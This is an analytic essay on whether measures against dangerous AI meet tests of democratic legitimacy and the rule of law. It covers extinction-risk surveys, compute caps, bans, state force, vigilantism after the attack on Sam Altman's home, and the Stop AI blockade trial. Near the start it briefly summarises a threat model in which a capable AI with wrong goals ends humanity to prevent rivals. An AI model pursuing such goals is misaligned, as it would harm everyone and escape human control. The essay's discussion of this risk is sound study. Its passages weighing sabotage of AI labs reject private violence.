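# Democratic legitimacy and the rule of law as tests for measures against dangerous AI

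## What measures against AI are in dispute, and by what tests are they judged?

Proposals to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) range from laws that make companies publish their safety plans to missile strikes on data centres. The more drastic proposals rest on the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, could kill every human being if it is built before anyone knows how to control it. People who accept this claim disagree about which measures it justifies, and many who reject it fear the measures more than AI itself. Much of the dispute is about long-standing questions of who may use force, under what rules, with whose agreement and for how long.

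### The extinction claim and the spread of estimates

Engineers create a modern AI system by running an automated training process, not by writing its behaviour line by line. The process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would plausibly end humanity, either to stop people building a rival to it or as a side effect of pursuing something else. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of this outcome. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky adds, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), that engineers usually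 learn from failures, but might not survive this one.

Since 2016, the group AI Impacts has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In its general question, it asks how likely AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the 2023 wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. The median answer in 2023 was 5%. In the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives 1% as the lower quartile in what appears to be the same survey.

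These numbers are rough measures of opinion. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. The question also combines extinction with a permanent loss of human power, which some people might survive.

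Estimates from named individuals vary more widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this is his personal view and that he rates the danger from today's models as low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but conceded that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to an interview reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates drawn from secondary sources, ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun.

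LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the best-known dissenter, has put the danger below that of an asteroid strike, the British magazine New Humanist reported in its Winter 2025 edition. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that she does not think the doomsday prediction is. In the same report, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, made the practical objection that a virus does not assemble itself from a design and that a small error in temperature or sequence ruins the work.

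So any government that acts on the extinction claim will be governing citizens and taking advice from experts whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands. That disagreement would matter less if all the proposed measures were mild.

### From disclosure to violence

The mildest measures let companies build what they like as long as they report it. In September 2026 California's governor signed bills of this kind. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), one sets up a framework for independent organisations to check AI systems against state law, and another creates a registry of AI auditors. Licensing is stricter because it requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a powerful system, much as a drug maker must before it sells a drug.

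A compute limit caps how much calculation may go into training a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Such a limit is attractive because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors have some hope of finding. The model treaty published by Scher and colleagues, the MIRI draft, would prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is less than their figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

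A ban forbids the development of superintelligence itself. The US senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw that development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and which urges the United States to seek agreements that extend the prohibition abroad. Supporters want a worldwide ban because, if the claim is right, a system built in another country would be just as deadly. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months.

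The remaining measures coerce those who refuse. Sanctions cut a state or company off from trade, finance or chips. Seizure means that officials confiscate hardware or oblige its owners to move it to monitored sites. The MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or their equivalent, outside such sites. That many H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the largest companies. A state can also damage a rival's project, either secretly through sabotage, such as corrupting its software, or openly through airstrikes. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that states enforcing a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He has since insisted that he meant only the conventional forces of states upholding a treaty.

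The most extreme measures are private attacks on property or people. Environmental activists have used sabotage for decades, and the Plowshares group damaged military property, including nuclear warheads, in the 1980s. In late 2025, New Humanist found little similar activity connected with AI, apart from a possible link to the "Zizians", a small cult-like group whose members face allegations of violence.

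This ranking is based on authority rather than harm. Private violence comes last because nobody has authorised it, even though a brick through an office window does far less damage than a missile or sanctions that impoverish a country. Arguments about "extreme measures" often make no progress partly because one side judges measures by the damage they do and the other by who authorised them.

### Legality and legitimacy

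Authorisation can mean legality or legitimacy. A measure is legal if the law in force permits it, whether or not that law is a good one. Legitimacy is the right to rule or to use force or, more loosely, wide acceptance of that right.

A measure can be legal without being legitimate, or the reverse. In 1952 South Africa's all-white parliament passed a law that obliged Black South Africans to carry pass books, which controlled where they could live and work. The statute was valid, and courts enforced it for decades, but very few people today would say the state had any right to impose it. The usual example of the reverse is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which was meant to stop the persecution of Kosovo's Albanians but had no authorisation from the United Nations Security Council. An independent international commission concluded the next year that the campaign had been illegal but legitimate.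 Many lawyers reject that verdict, and some are more troubled by the precedent than by the war itself. But even people who think the verdict is wrong can understand what "illegal but legitimate" means, which shows that the two ideas are distinct.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard descriptive account of legitimacy. In a 1919 lecture he defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. By "legitimate" he meant that people accept the claim, whether out of tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, or belief in the validity of rules and the offices they create. Modern states depend mostly on the last of these. On Weber's account, legitimacy is a social fact that a researcher could measure with a survey, and a cruel regime may have a lot of it.

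A normative account sets out when people *ought* to accept a claim to rule. The American philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when those who wield it follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, infers that officials must be able to justify what they do by "public reason", meaning reasons open to every citizen. Rawls thought that on fundamental questions these reasons could include uncontroversial scientific findings. This condition is a problem for a ban on superintelligence, because the central finding, the size of the risk, is highly controversial. An advocate of a ban could answer that citizens who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 50% might still agree on how cautious a society should be when its experts are this divided, and that the ban could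 rest on that agreement.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a narrower route to legitimacy, which he called the service conception. An authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgement. A pilot who obeys air traffic control is an everyday example. An AI regulator might also qualify, since companies already want to avoid killing their customers, and a regulator with access to every laboratory might know better than any one company which training run is dangerous. As Rost notes, however, the service conception depends on people being able to check the authority's track record. Air traffic control has such a record, but an agency whose whole purpose is to prevent something that has never happened would find it very hard to show a doubter which of its orders had been necessary.

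Expertise alone does not settle the matter under either account. The philosopher David Estlund named the inference from "you know better" to "you may give orders" the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, Hinton could be right about superintelligence and still have no authority to close a data centre.

### What makes a rule a law

Legality, too, takes more than an official's signature. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) the American jurist Lon Fuller told the story of a king named Rex, who sets out to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways, each of which leaves his subjects with nothing they can follow. From the failures Fuller derived eight requirements:

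1. There must be general rules, rather than a fresh decision for each case.
2. The authorities must publish them.
3. The rules must apply to future conduct and not reach back into the past.
4. People must be able to understand them.
5. They must not contradict one another.
6. Obedience must be possible.
7. The rules must not change so often that nobody can plan by them.
8. Officials must actually apply the rules as announced.

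Fuller treated most of these as matters of degree, but held that a total failure in any one leaves no legal system. Together they describe much of what lawyers mean by the rule of law, which also requires independent courts and laws that bind officials as well as citizens. Yudkowsky relies on the same idea when he defends lawful force on the grounds that people can predict it and so avoid it.

Different measures against AI have trouble with different requirements of the rule of law. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is clear but less stable, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computation every year, so the cap will have to change to keep serving its purpose. A prohibition on research that "advances toward" superintelligence can remain unchanged for decades, but a graduate student may not know whether her thesis violates it. Secret sabotage fails at the outset,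 because its targets cannot look up the rule they have supposedly broken.

Fuller's requirements don't test the content of a measure or how it came about, so judging either requires further tests. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the requirements are principles of efficient craftsmanship, and that poisoning has such principles too. A government could publish a clear, stable and general law that was also monstrous.

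### Five tests

Five such tests recur in arguments about AI.

- Lawful enforcement by states: only a public authority may use force, and only under a law that was already in place. The test guards against vigilantes, and against officials who invent their powers as they go.
- Due process: anyone whom a measure deprives of liberty, property or livelihood must have notice, a fair hearing and independent review. The harm in view is error or malice, as when inspectors shut the wrong laboratory on a bad tip.
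- Proportionality: a measure must serve a legitimate aim, actually advance it, restrict no more than it needs to and cost no more than it protects. Without this test a sound aim could excuse almost anything done in its name.
- Consent: the affected publics, meaning everyone whose life the measure or its absence would change, must have a real say. This protects the many from a few people, whether frightened experts or confident executives, who would decide for them.
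- Reversibility: it must be possible to undo the measure, and as far as possible its effects, if the reasons for it turn out to be wrong. The danger here is the emergency power that outlives its emergency.

No single author appears to have proposed all five tests as a set, and their origins differ. The demand for lawful state enforcement combines Weber's monopoly of force with the English doctrine that officials are subject to the ordinary law like everyone else, which A. V. Dicey made famous in 1885. Due process goes back to Magna Carta in 1215 and entered the United States Constitution through the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Administrative courts in nineteenth-century Prussia first used proportionality as a check on the police, and constitutional courts in Germany and elsewhere later extended it to legislation. Consent is John Locke's test of government, broadened by the maxim, which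 medieval lawyers took from Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. Reversibility is the newest as a separate test. Economists formalised it in the 1970s to value keeping options open, such as the option to leave a valley unflooded, although the Roman republic had already limited its dictators to six months.

In writing on AI, the New Humanist essay comes closest to applying the full set of tests. It credits the European Union's AI Act with consent and representation, due process and proportionality, but faults it on reversibility because the Act provides for periodic reviews and has no expiry clause. The essay also insists that action against AI must remain based in law.

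### When the tests pull apart

Suppose a government learns on Monday that a training run will finish on Friday, and its scientists fear that nobody will be able to control the resulting system. It invokes an emergency statute, orders a ninety-day halt to every run above a certain size, and has police seal the buildings on Tuesday. The ban works, but only a small circle of officials has seen the evidence, and the legislature has not debated any of this.

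The ban does well on lawful enforcement if the statute covers the case, on reversibility because the order expires, and on the part of proportionality that concerns effectiveness. The companies get their hearing late. The public has had no say, and holding a debate first would fix that, but it would take longer than four days. The run would finish in the meantime and a ban would then achieve nothing, so seeking more consent would make the ban less proportionate.

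Real proposals face the same difficulty. In 2024 Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in the journal *Science* for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". The magazine *New Humanist* objected that speed rarely leaves time for public debate.

Much depends on how the tests are combined. Rost sets six conditions for any proposal to give an AI system a role in government and treats each as necessary, so a proposal that fails one is rejected, though he admits that existing institutions do not satisfy all six perfectly. Someone who applied the five tests that way would have to reject the emergency ban, even if the scientists were right. The alternative is to weigh the tests against each other, so that great effectiveness can make up for a lack of debate. This would allow the ban, but it is risky because governments that want to skip debate tend to believe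 that their emergency justifies it.

Defenders of the ban can also ask why the test of consent should apply only to the government. The company did not consult anyone either, and Rost records that some researchers regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. The traditional reply is that a state needs authorisation to coerce people, while a private firm needs none to do what the law allows. That reply works well for most products, but less well for one that could kill people who never bought it, if the extinction claim is correct.

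## Why should it matter whether a state or a private person uses the force?

Anyone who calls for a binding ban on superintelligence is calling for force, because officials would eventually have to stop somebody who ignored it. Some opponents of a ban argue that if the danger could justify police raids or even missiles, it must also justify vigilantism, meaning force by private people who claim to do what the law should do. They conclude that a belief with that consequence can't be right. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in the aftermath, partly to explain why a case for state force isn't a case for vigilantism.

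He deals with its last step briefly, saying that whether a belief might tempt someone to violence doesn't affect whether it is true. Most of the essay is about the earlier step, from lawful force to private violence.

### Force that people can see coming

Yudkowsky starts from a remark by the American humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who wrote that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. A person who won't pay the tax gets a fine, a person who won't pay the fine goes to jail, and the guards will shoot a prisoner who tries to escape. Yudkowsky accepts all of this, and he does not think a bullet does less damage when an agent of the state fires it. But he emphasizes that anyone can avoid the force by learning the tax rules and paying.

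Yudkowsky argues that lawful force in a well-run country generally comes from a few known sources, which for an American are the country, the state, the county and the city. A person of ordinary ability can find out what each one demands. Private violence makes it impossible to know all the sources. An AI researcher can't look up what a stranger with a grievance wants from her, so she can never be sure of avoiding his violence. Yudkowsky admits that laws which meet this standard may still be terrible, like a rule that takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest, but the peasant can at least avoid a beating by handing over the grain. He thinks most people feel this difference and are much less frightened by a neighbour who campaigns for a law than by one who calls for violence in the streets.

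Yudkowsky would leave products that endanger only willing buyers to the buyers and sellers, and products that harm bystanders, such as cigarettes, to local law. But he thinks a ban on superintelligence would have to be international to work, with no exceptions, even for Iceland, because distance protects nobody from it. He made the same point to the people behind a proposed national halt to new data centres, and they later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

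No private attacker could impose a rule of that reach, and the industry as Yudkowsky describes it has no single target whose loss would stop it. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his laboratory, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI altogether, its researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, since customers want more chips than Nvidia can make. Shutting down 5% of the world's AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because he thinks everyone would still die slightly later.

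For Yudkowsky, it doesn't matter how certain a would-be attacker is of the danger. He compares the attacker to a parent who starts killing puppies because a child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis.

### Is private violence really futile?

Several people who replied to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* thought this was too simple. One pointed out that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman does have something to do with AI, and that anyone tempted to attack him is probably thinking about the time it would gain. Another argued that delay has value because, if Google's laboratory closed, the world might gain some months to pass laws or learn how to control the technology.

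This objection has some merit, because Yudkowsky wants a treaty, treaties take years, and extra months are worth something to anyone hoping for one. His better argument is that violence gains very little time and makes the treaty harder to get, because the movement loses the sympathy of the public and of politicians. That is an empirical claim, and he supports it only with a general reference to statistics.

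The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and counted 53% of the nonviolent ones as successes, against 26% of the violent ones. But those campaigns tried to topple governments, expel occupiers or secede, which is very different from trying to regulate an industry. Laboratory experiments are a closer match. In 2021 Orazani and colleagues pooled studies in which people read news reports about violent or nonviolent protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect.

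A reader who had reviewed this literature was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest doesn't, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Others trusted the research less. Journals may be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works, and people can be too frightened of a violent group that has won to call it violent. One reader counted the Weathermen, who bombed American government buildings in the 1970s, as a success because some of them later got good university posts. Another noted that this is a poor measure because it concerns the members' careers, not their aims.

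On balance the evidence favours peaceful methods, but not strongly enough to be the only argument against violence. If the only objection were that violence doesn't work, one good example of it working would remove that objection.

### If violence worked

Suppose Yudkowsky is wrong about the industry, and there is a single machine that nobody could rebuild for ten years. If one person with a sledgehammer could get to it, would she be entitled to smash it?

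One reader described people's unease when they expect to hear "terrorism is wrong" and instead get a long argument that terrorism wouldn't work. According to the same reader, when someone on social media asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it did work, he denied having said so and linked to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". In it, he argued that evolution gave people brains that readily mistake a grab for power for a service to the tribe. Someone who concludes that the common good requires her to do something terrible should therefore suspect her own reasoning, even if there is a machine worth destroying.

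John Locke had made a related point in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He imagined people living without a government, each with the right to punish anyone who breaks the moral law. This works badly because people judge their own cases. Self-love makes them lenient towards themselves and their friends, and anger makes them too harsh towards everyone else. Locke's remedy was a settled public law, an impartial judge, and an authority able to enforce the judge's decisions. People who join such a society give up their private right to punish.

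The woman with the sledgehammer is a judge in her own case. She has decided how likely extinction is, though experts disagree, and that her blow would lower the risk enough to justify the damage. Other people think their survival depends on AI. John K. Clark wrote in reply to Yudkowsky that everybody reading the essay will be dead within a century without AI, but may not be with it. Somebody who held that view strongly enough could decide that campaigners for a ban were killing him, and attack them in what he believed was self-defence. Both people might be sincere, which is why Locke wanted someone other than the parties to judge.

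As an exception, Locke allowed a traveller to kill a robber who attacks him on the road, because the law cannot intervene in time or restore his life afterwards. Some opponents of AI talk as if they were in the traveller's position. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", in a speech reported in Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Krueger was urging non-violent action, but others could take the image as a justification for violence.

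Using force against an AI engineer doesn't fit the robber case well. The robber is attacking now, his victim can see it, and killing him ends the attack. The engineer is doing a lawful job that may or may not contribute to a catastrophe at some unknown date, and if Yudkowsky is right about the industry, the work will go on without her. The futility argument is therefore moral as well as tactical. Force that can't avert a threat doesn't count as defence against it, so an attacker who can't stop AI can't claim defence, the best excuse available. An attacker who could stop it would still have to show that the threat was near enough and certain enough.

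Immanuel Kant's objection in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) is that even good and law-abiding people would wrong one another if they lived without public law. Each would do what seemed right to him, and none would have any reason to defer to the others. A person who forces another to comply with her private view of what is right treats her own will as law for an equal. Only a will that represents everybody can make law for them all, and in practice that means public institutions. On this view, the woman with the sledgehammer does wrong even if she is impartial, right about extinction and successful.

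Her defenders can answer that the company is also acting on its private judgement, and risking everyone's life. A Kantian should concede this. But it implies that both of them must submit to a common law, which is what advocates of a ban are asking for, not that one private judge may overrule another.

Kant's position led him to deny that subjects ever have a right to revolt, a view few people now accept without qualification. Arthur Ripstein, a modern interpreter of Kant, argues that a regime such as Nazi Germany ruled by force without law, so it was not a state in Kant's sense and its subjects were not bound to obey it.

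A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will not be persuaded by Kant and may say that gaining ten years justifies breaking one machine. She still has to ask what would happen if everyone who foresaw a catastrophe acted on the same principle, including people who think a ban would cause one. The case against private force therefore holds even though the futility argument fails, but it rests on premises about bias and equality that some people reject.

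### When the state is the capricious one

The most searching reply to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* came from a critic who agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that it comes from states. The critic's example was the English Civil War. Charles I had raised taxes without Parliament's consent and jailed people without charge, and Parliament took up arms against him in 1642. The critic thinks Parliament's force was legitimate because Parliament followed norms that the king was breaking, and that its official standing mattered little.

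The history supports only part of this. Parliament was a centuries-old institution with an acknowledged share in making law, not a band of vigilantes, and it relied heavily on that position. Its fidelity to the old norms also didn't last. In December 1648 the army expelled the members who wanted to negotiate with the king, and those who remained set up a court without precedent in English law, which sentenced him to death. Another reader predicted this kind of drift in general terms, saying that violent uprisings give power to whoever is best at violence, who may want something quite different from what the founders wanted.

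But the broader objection is sound. A reader who lives in Russia wrote that the difference between lawful and unlawful violence had seemed strangely unintuitive, and later worked out why. Russian laws on fraud and extremism, as this reader describes them, are so broad that almost everyone has broken one, and officials then choose whom to punish. Obeying such laws therefore protects nobody. In Fuller's terms, the state has made compliance impossible and does not apply its rules as announced. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to "a high-functioning ideal state", and the Russian case shows that the claim depends on that condition.

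A private group could also use force predictably. An underground group might, for example, publish a clear rule that it will wreck any computer used for a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and never touch anything else. Its violence would be as easy to predict and avoid as a speeding fine, and it would add only one new source of force. Hardly anyone would accept its authority, so predictability cannot be the only difference between a state and a vigilante. Locke would have noticed that the group lacks an impartial judge, and Kant that it has no standing to make law for people who never agreed to it.

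The objection about capricious states has a fairly good answer where elections and courts still function. Locke thought that people could resort to arms, or "appeal to heaven", only when there was no judge on earth to hear them. A working democracy has such a judge, even for people who lose a vote on AI. An American who fears superintelligence can publish, sue, lobby and vote, and the halt to data centres shows that politicians sometimes change a proposal when a critic points out a flaw in it.

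One reader asked what happens when the law refuses to act because technology companies have bought the legislators. That could happen, and enough lobbying would weaken the argument for leaving force to the state. But to justify an attack this way, a would-be attacker would need evidence that the lawful channels were closed, not just that they had so far produced the wrong result, since everyone who loses an election could say that. Slowness is a more serious worry than corruption, because a legislature may be open to persuasion and still act too late.

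The answer does not work for people who live under a government they cannot vote out. The case against private force in those countries has to rest on the futility argument, Locke's warning about bias, or Kant's stricter view.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The man accused of the April attack is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. Prosecutors allege that he threw the device over a fence at Altman's house and fled, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). They say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, told security guards there that he wanted to kill everyone inside, and carried a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives. An exterior gate caught fire, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), but nobody was hurt.

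He faces state and federal charges. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. Three weeks earlier, his public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In the U.S. Department of Justice announcement of the federal charges, an FBI official described the attack as an escalation "from intent to action".

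The court heard on 8 July that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which sends some defendants with mental disorders to treatment instead of trial. The defence was not seeking diversion at that stage, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

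OpenAI made the arrest public. Two activist groups came under scrutiny: PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in building the most powerful systems, and Stop AI, which breaks the law to press for a permanent worldwide ban. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had heard that both groups had explicitly rejected the accused man's open interest in violence. That is second-hand, but it fits Yudkowsky's account that the movement's leaders were begging their followers to stay peaceful, more loudly than before. He wrote that Altman should fear nothing beyond the ordinary force of the law, "nor fire in the night".

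Stop AI already had reason to worry about its own members. In December 2025, one of them disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. Gazetteer SF reported that the group still hadn't seen him when another member went on trial the following year, and that she used a livestreamed press conference to ask him to get in touch.

Some critics go further and blame the warnings. They argue that if enough people hear that AI companies may kill everyone, a listener will eventually turn violent, whatever the speakers intended. Yudkowsky partly agrees, accepting that society has good reason to penalise a faction that gains from violence even when its leaders disown it, because otherwise leaders could send out assassins and then deny them. But he doesn't think violence helps his side. He cites opponents who had taunted believers for failing to turn violent,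 and infers that they expected violence to help their own cause. (One post he quoted turned out to be a joke making much the same point as his.) He also argues that a movement can ask its followers to behave but can't guarantee that none of them will be mentally ill, and that if this possibility were enough to silence a warning, nobody could warn the public about any grave danger.

### Breaking the law without violence

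Protest can take many forms between petitioning and violence. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the police told them that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain.

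The standard account of when such lawbreaking is acceptable comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change the law or government policy. Those who commit it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and show their general respect for law by accepting the penalty. The law they break need not be the one they object to, so they may trespass to protest a policy that has nothing to do with trespass.

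Rawls thought such a breach was justified in a nearly just society if it met three conditions. The injustice must be substantial and clear, preferably a denial of equal basic liberties. The protesters must normally have tried legal appeals in good faith and found the majority unmoved. They must also show some restraint if many other groups have equally strong complaints, because society might stop working if all of them broke the law at once.

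The OpenAI blockade fits the definition reasonably well. The protesters acted in the open, hurt nobody and stayed to face arrest. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, told Gazetteer SF before her trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. The chain fits less well, because Rawls warned that interference with other people's liberties obscures the civil character of a protest, and locking a door goes beyond addressing people to obstructing them.

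The blockade is hard to justify under the conditions for civil disobedience. People can't see that OpenAI is endangering humanity as plainly as they can see that a state has denied some of its citizens the vote. Rawls preferred not to extend civil disobedience to economic policy, partly because such questions depend on speculative beliefs and masses of statistics, which leave reasonable people disagreeing. The extinction claim has the same difficulty. Defenders of the blockade can reply that the injustice doesn't depend on whether the catastrophe happens. Imposing even a modest risk of death on people who have not agreed to it may be unjust, much as firing a gun into a crowd is wrong even if the bullet misses.

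Candice Delmas would give protesters more latitude. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in peril, also require people to resist under serious injustice. This resistance need not be civil in Rawls's sense. It may be covert or offensive, evade punishment and, in some cases, use force. The Americans who helped slaves escape broke the law in secret because publicity would have defeated the purpose, and Delmas sees no reason to think worse of them for it. She thinks uncivil acts can be justified in today's democracies too. Her limits include respect for other people's basic interests and a preference for the least harmful means that will work.

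A duty to rescue people in peril should be strongest when the peril includes everyone, as it might with AI, but the harm in Delmas's best examples was not uncertain. The people who hid escaped slaves could see the injustice without forecasting anything, and they knew that a hidden family was free for another night. Someone who secretly damages an AI company is relying on a disputed prediction, and secrecy prevents anyone else from testing it. The argument for publicity is therefore stronger where the harm is uncertain, and Delmas's examples do not weaken it.

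### Necessity in court

A protester who says she acted to save lives may also have a legal defence. American courts recognise necessity as a defence for people who break a law to avoid a worse harm. The textbook case is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard.

The leading federal decision on protesters is *United States v. Schoon* (1991). About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed fake blood on the counters and walls. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, listed what a defendant who pleads necessity must show:

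1. She faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser.
2. She acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. She reasonably expected her conduct to avert that harm directly.
4. She had no legal alternative.

The court went further and held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, in which people break one law to protest against another law or policy. It based its reasons on the elements of the necessity defense. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted does not count as a harm. Putting fake blood on a counter cannot by itself end a war, because legislators would still have to change their minds. And since anyone can petition Congress, protesters always have a legal alternative, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

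Of these elements, the OpenAI blockade best meets the first, because a locked door is obviously the lesser evil if the extinction claim is correct. It does badly on imminence, since nobody thought OpenAI would create superintelligence that Saturday. The chain also had no direct effect on the danger, since it only blocked one entrance until the police cut it. The blockaders had a legal alternative a few feet away, which the officers had pointed out.

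People who fear AI have a reasonable complaint about imminence. The last opportunity to prevent a harm can come long before the harm itself, so a rule that allows action only at the final moment can block prevention even when there was plenty of warning. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law published in 1962, omits the word. Its test is whether the defendant believed that the act was necessary to avoid a greater evil. Even under that version, the act has to be capable of avoiding the evil, and Yudkowsky's point about replaceable parts applies as much to using a padlock as to throwing a petrol bomb.

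Juries sometimes acquit protesters anyway. In October 2007 Greenpeace activists climbed the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal-fired power station in Kent, England, and painted the prime minister's first name on it. Removing the paint cost about £30,000, and prosecutors charged six people with criminal damage. In September 2008 a jury acquitted all six after hearing the American climate scientist James Hansen testify about the harm the plant's emissions would do.

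The defence in Kingsnorth came from a statute, although the case is often described as a victory for necessity. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse for damaging property if she does it to protect other property that she believes needs immediate protection, by means that she believes are reasonable. Her beliefs must be honest but need not be justified. This test is much more generous than the one in *Schoon*, and it would suit someone who sincerely believes that AI threatens extinction very well. It would also suit people with any other sincere belief, which brings back Kant's worry about one person's convictions becoming a rule for everyone else. The verdict set no precedent, because English juries give no reasons and their verdicts do not bind later courts.

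A defendant who pleads necessity still differs importantly from a vigilante, because she submits her judgement to a public body afterwards and accepts that the court may reject it. An official who openly breaks the law in an emergency may also submit to review by a public body.

### The blockade on trial

Kaufmyn's trial tested this in a San Francisco state court, which *Schoon* does not bind. California's version of the defence requires the defendant to prove that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided, and reasonably believed that the act was necessary. She must also not have substantially contributed to the emergency.

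Gazetteer SF reported as the trial opened that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. The defence had subpoenaed Altman, hoping he would testify about the dangers of AI. Kaufmyn could cite his remark that the worst outcome would be "lights out for all of us". A court quashed the subpoena in December 2025.

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent critic of uncontrolled AI development, did testify for her. The jury had heard an eminent scientist for the defense, as the Kingsnorth jury had, but it convicted her on all four counts: trespass with intent to interfere with a business, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Neither the San Francisco District Attorney nor Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* mentions whether the judge instructed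 the jury on necessity, so the verdict may mean that the jurors rejected that defense or only that they thought she had committed the acts.

Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns, which would leave three convictions. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail. Begert sentenced her to 14 days, of which she would serve seven because each day in custody counts double. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. Democracy Now! described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting AI development.

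The police have arrested several other members of Stop AI since 2024, but Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. She told Gazetteer SF that the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans" and that she would go on organising. The group had begun to move its demonstrations from the AI companies to City Hall before the court order because, she said, legislators are the ones who need to stop those companies.

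## Can a treaty make force lawful against a country that never signed it?

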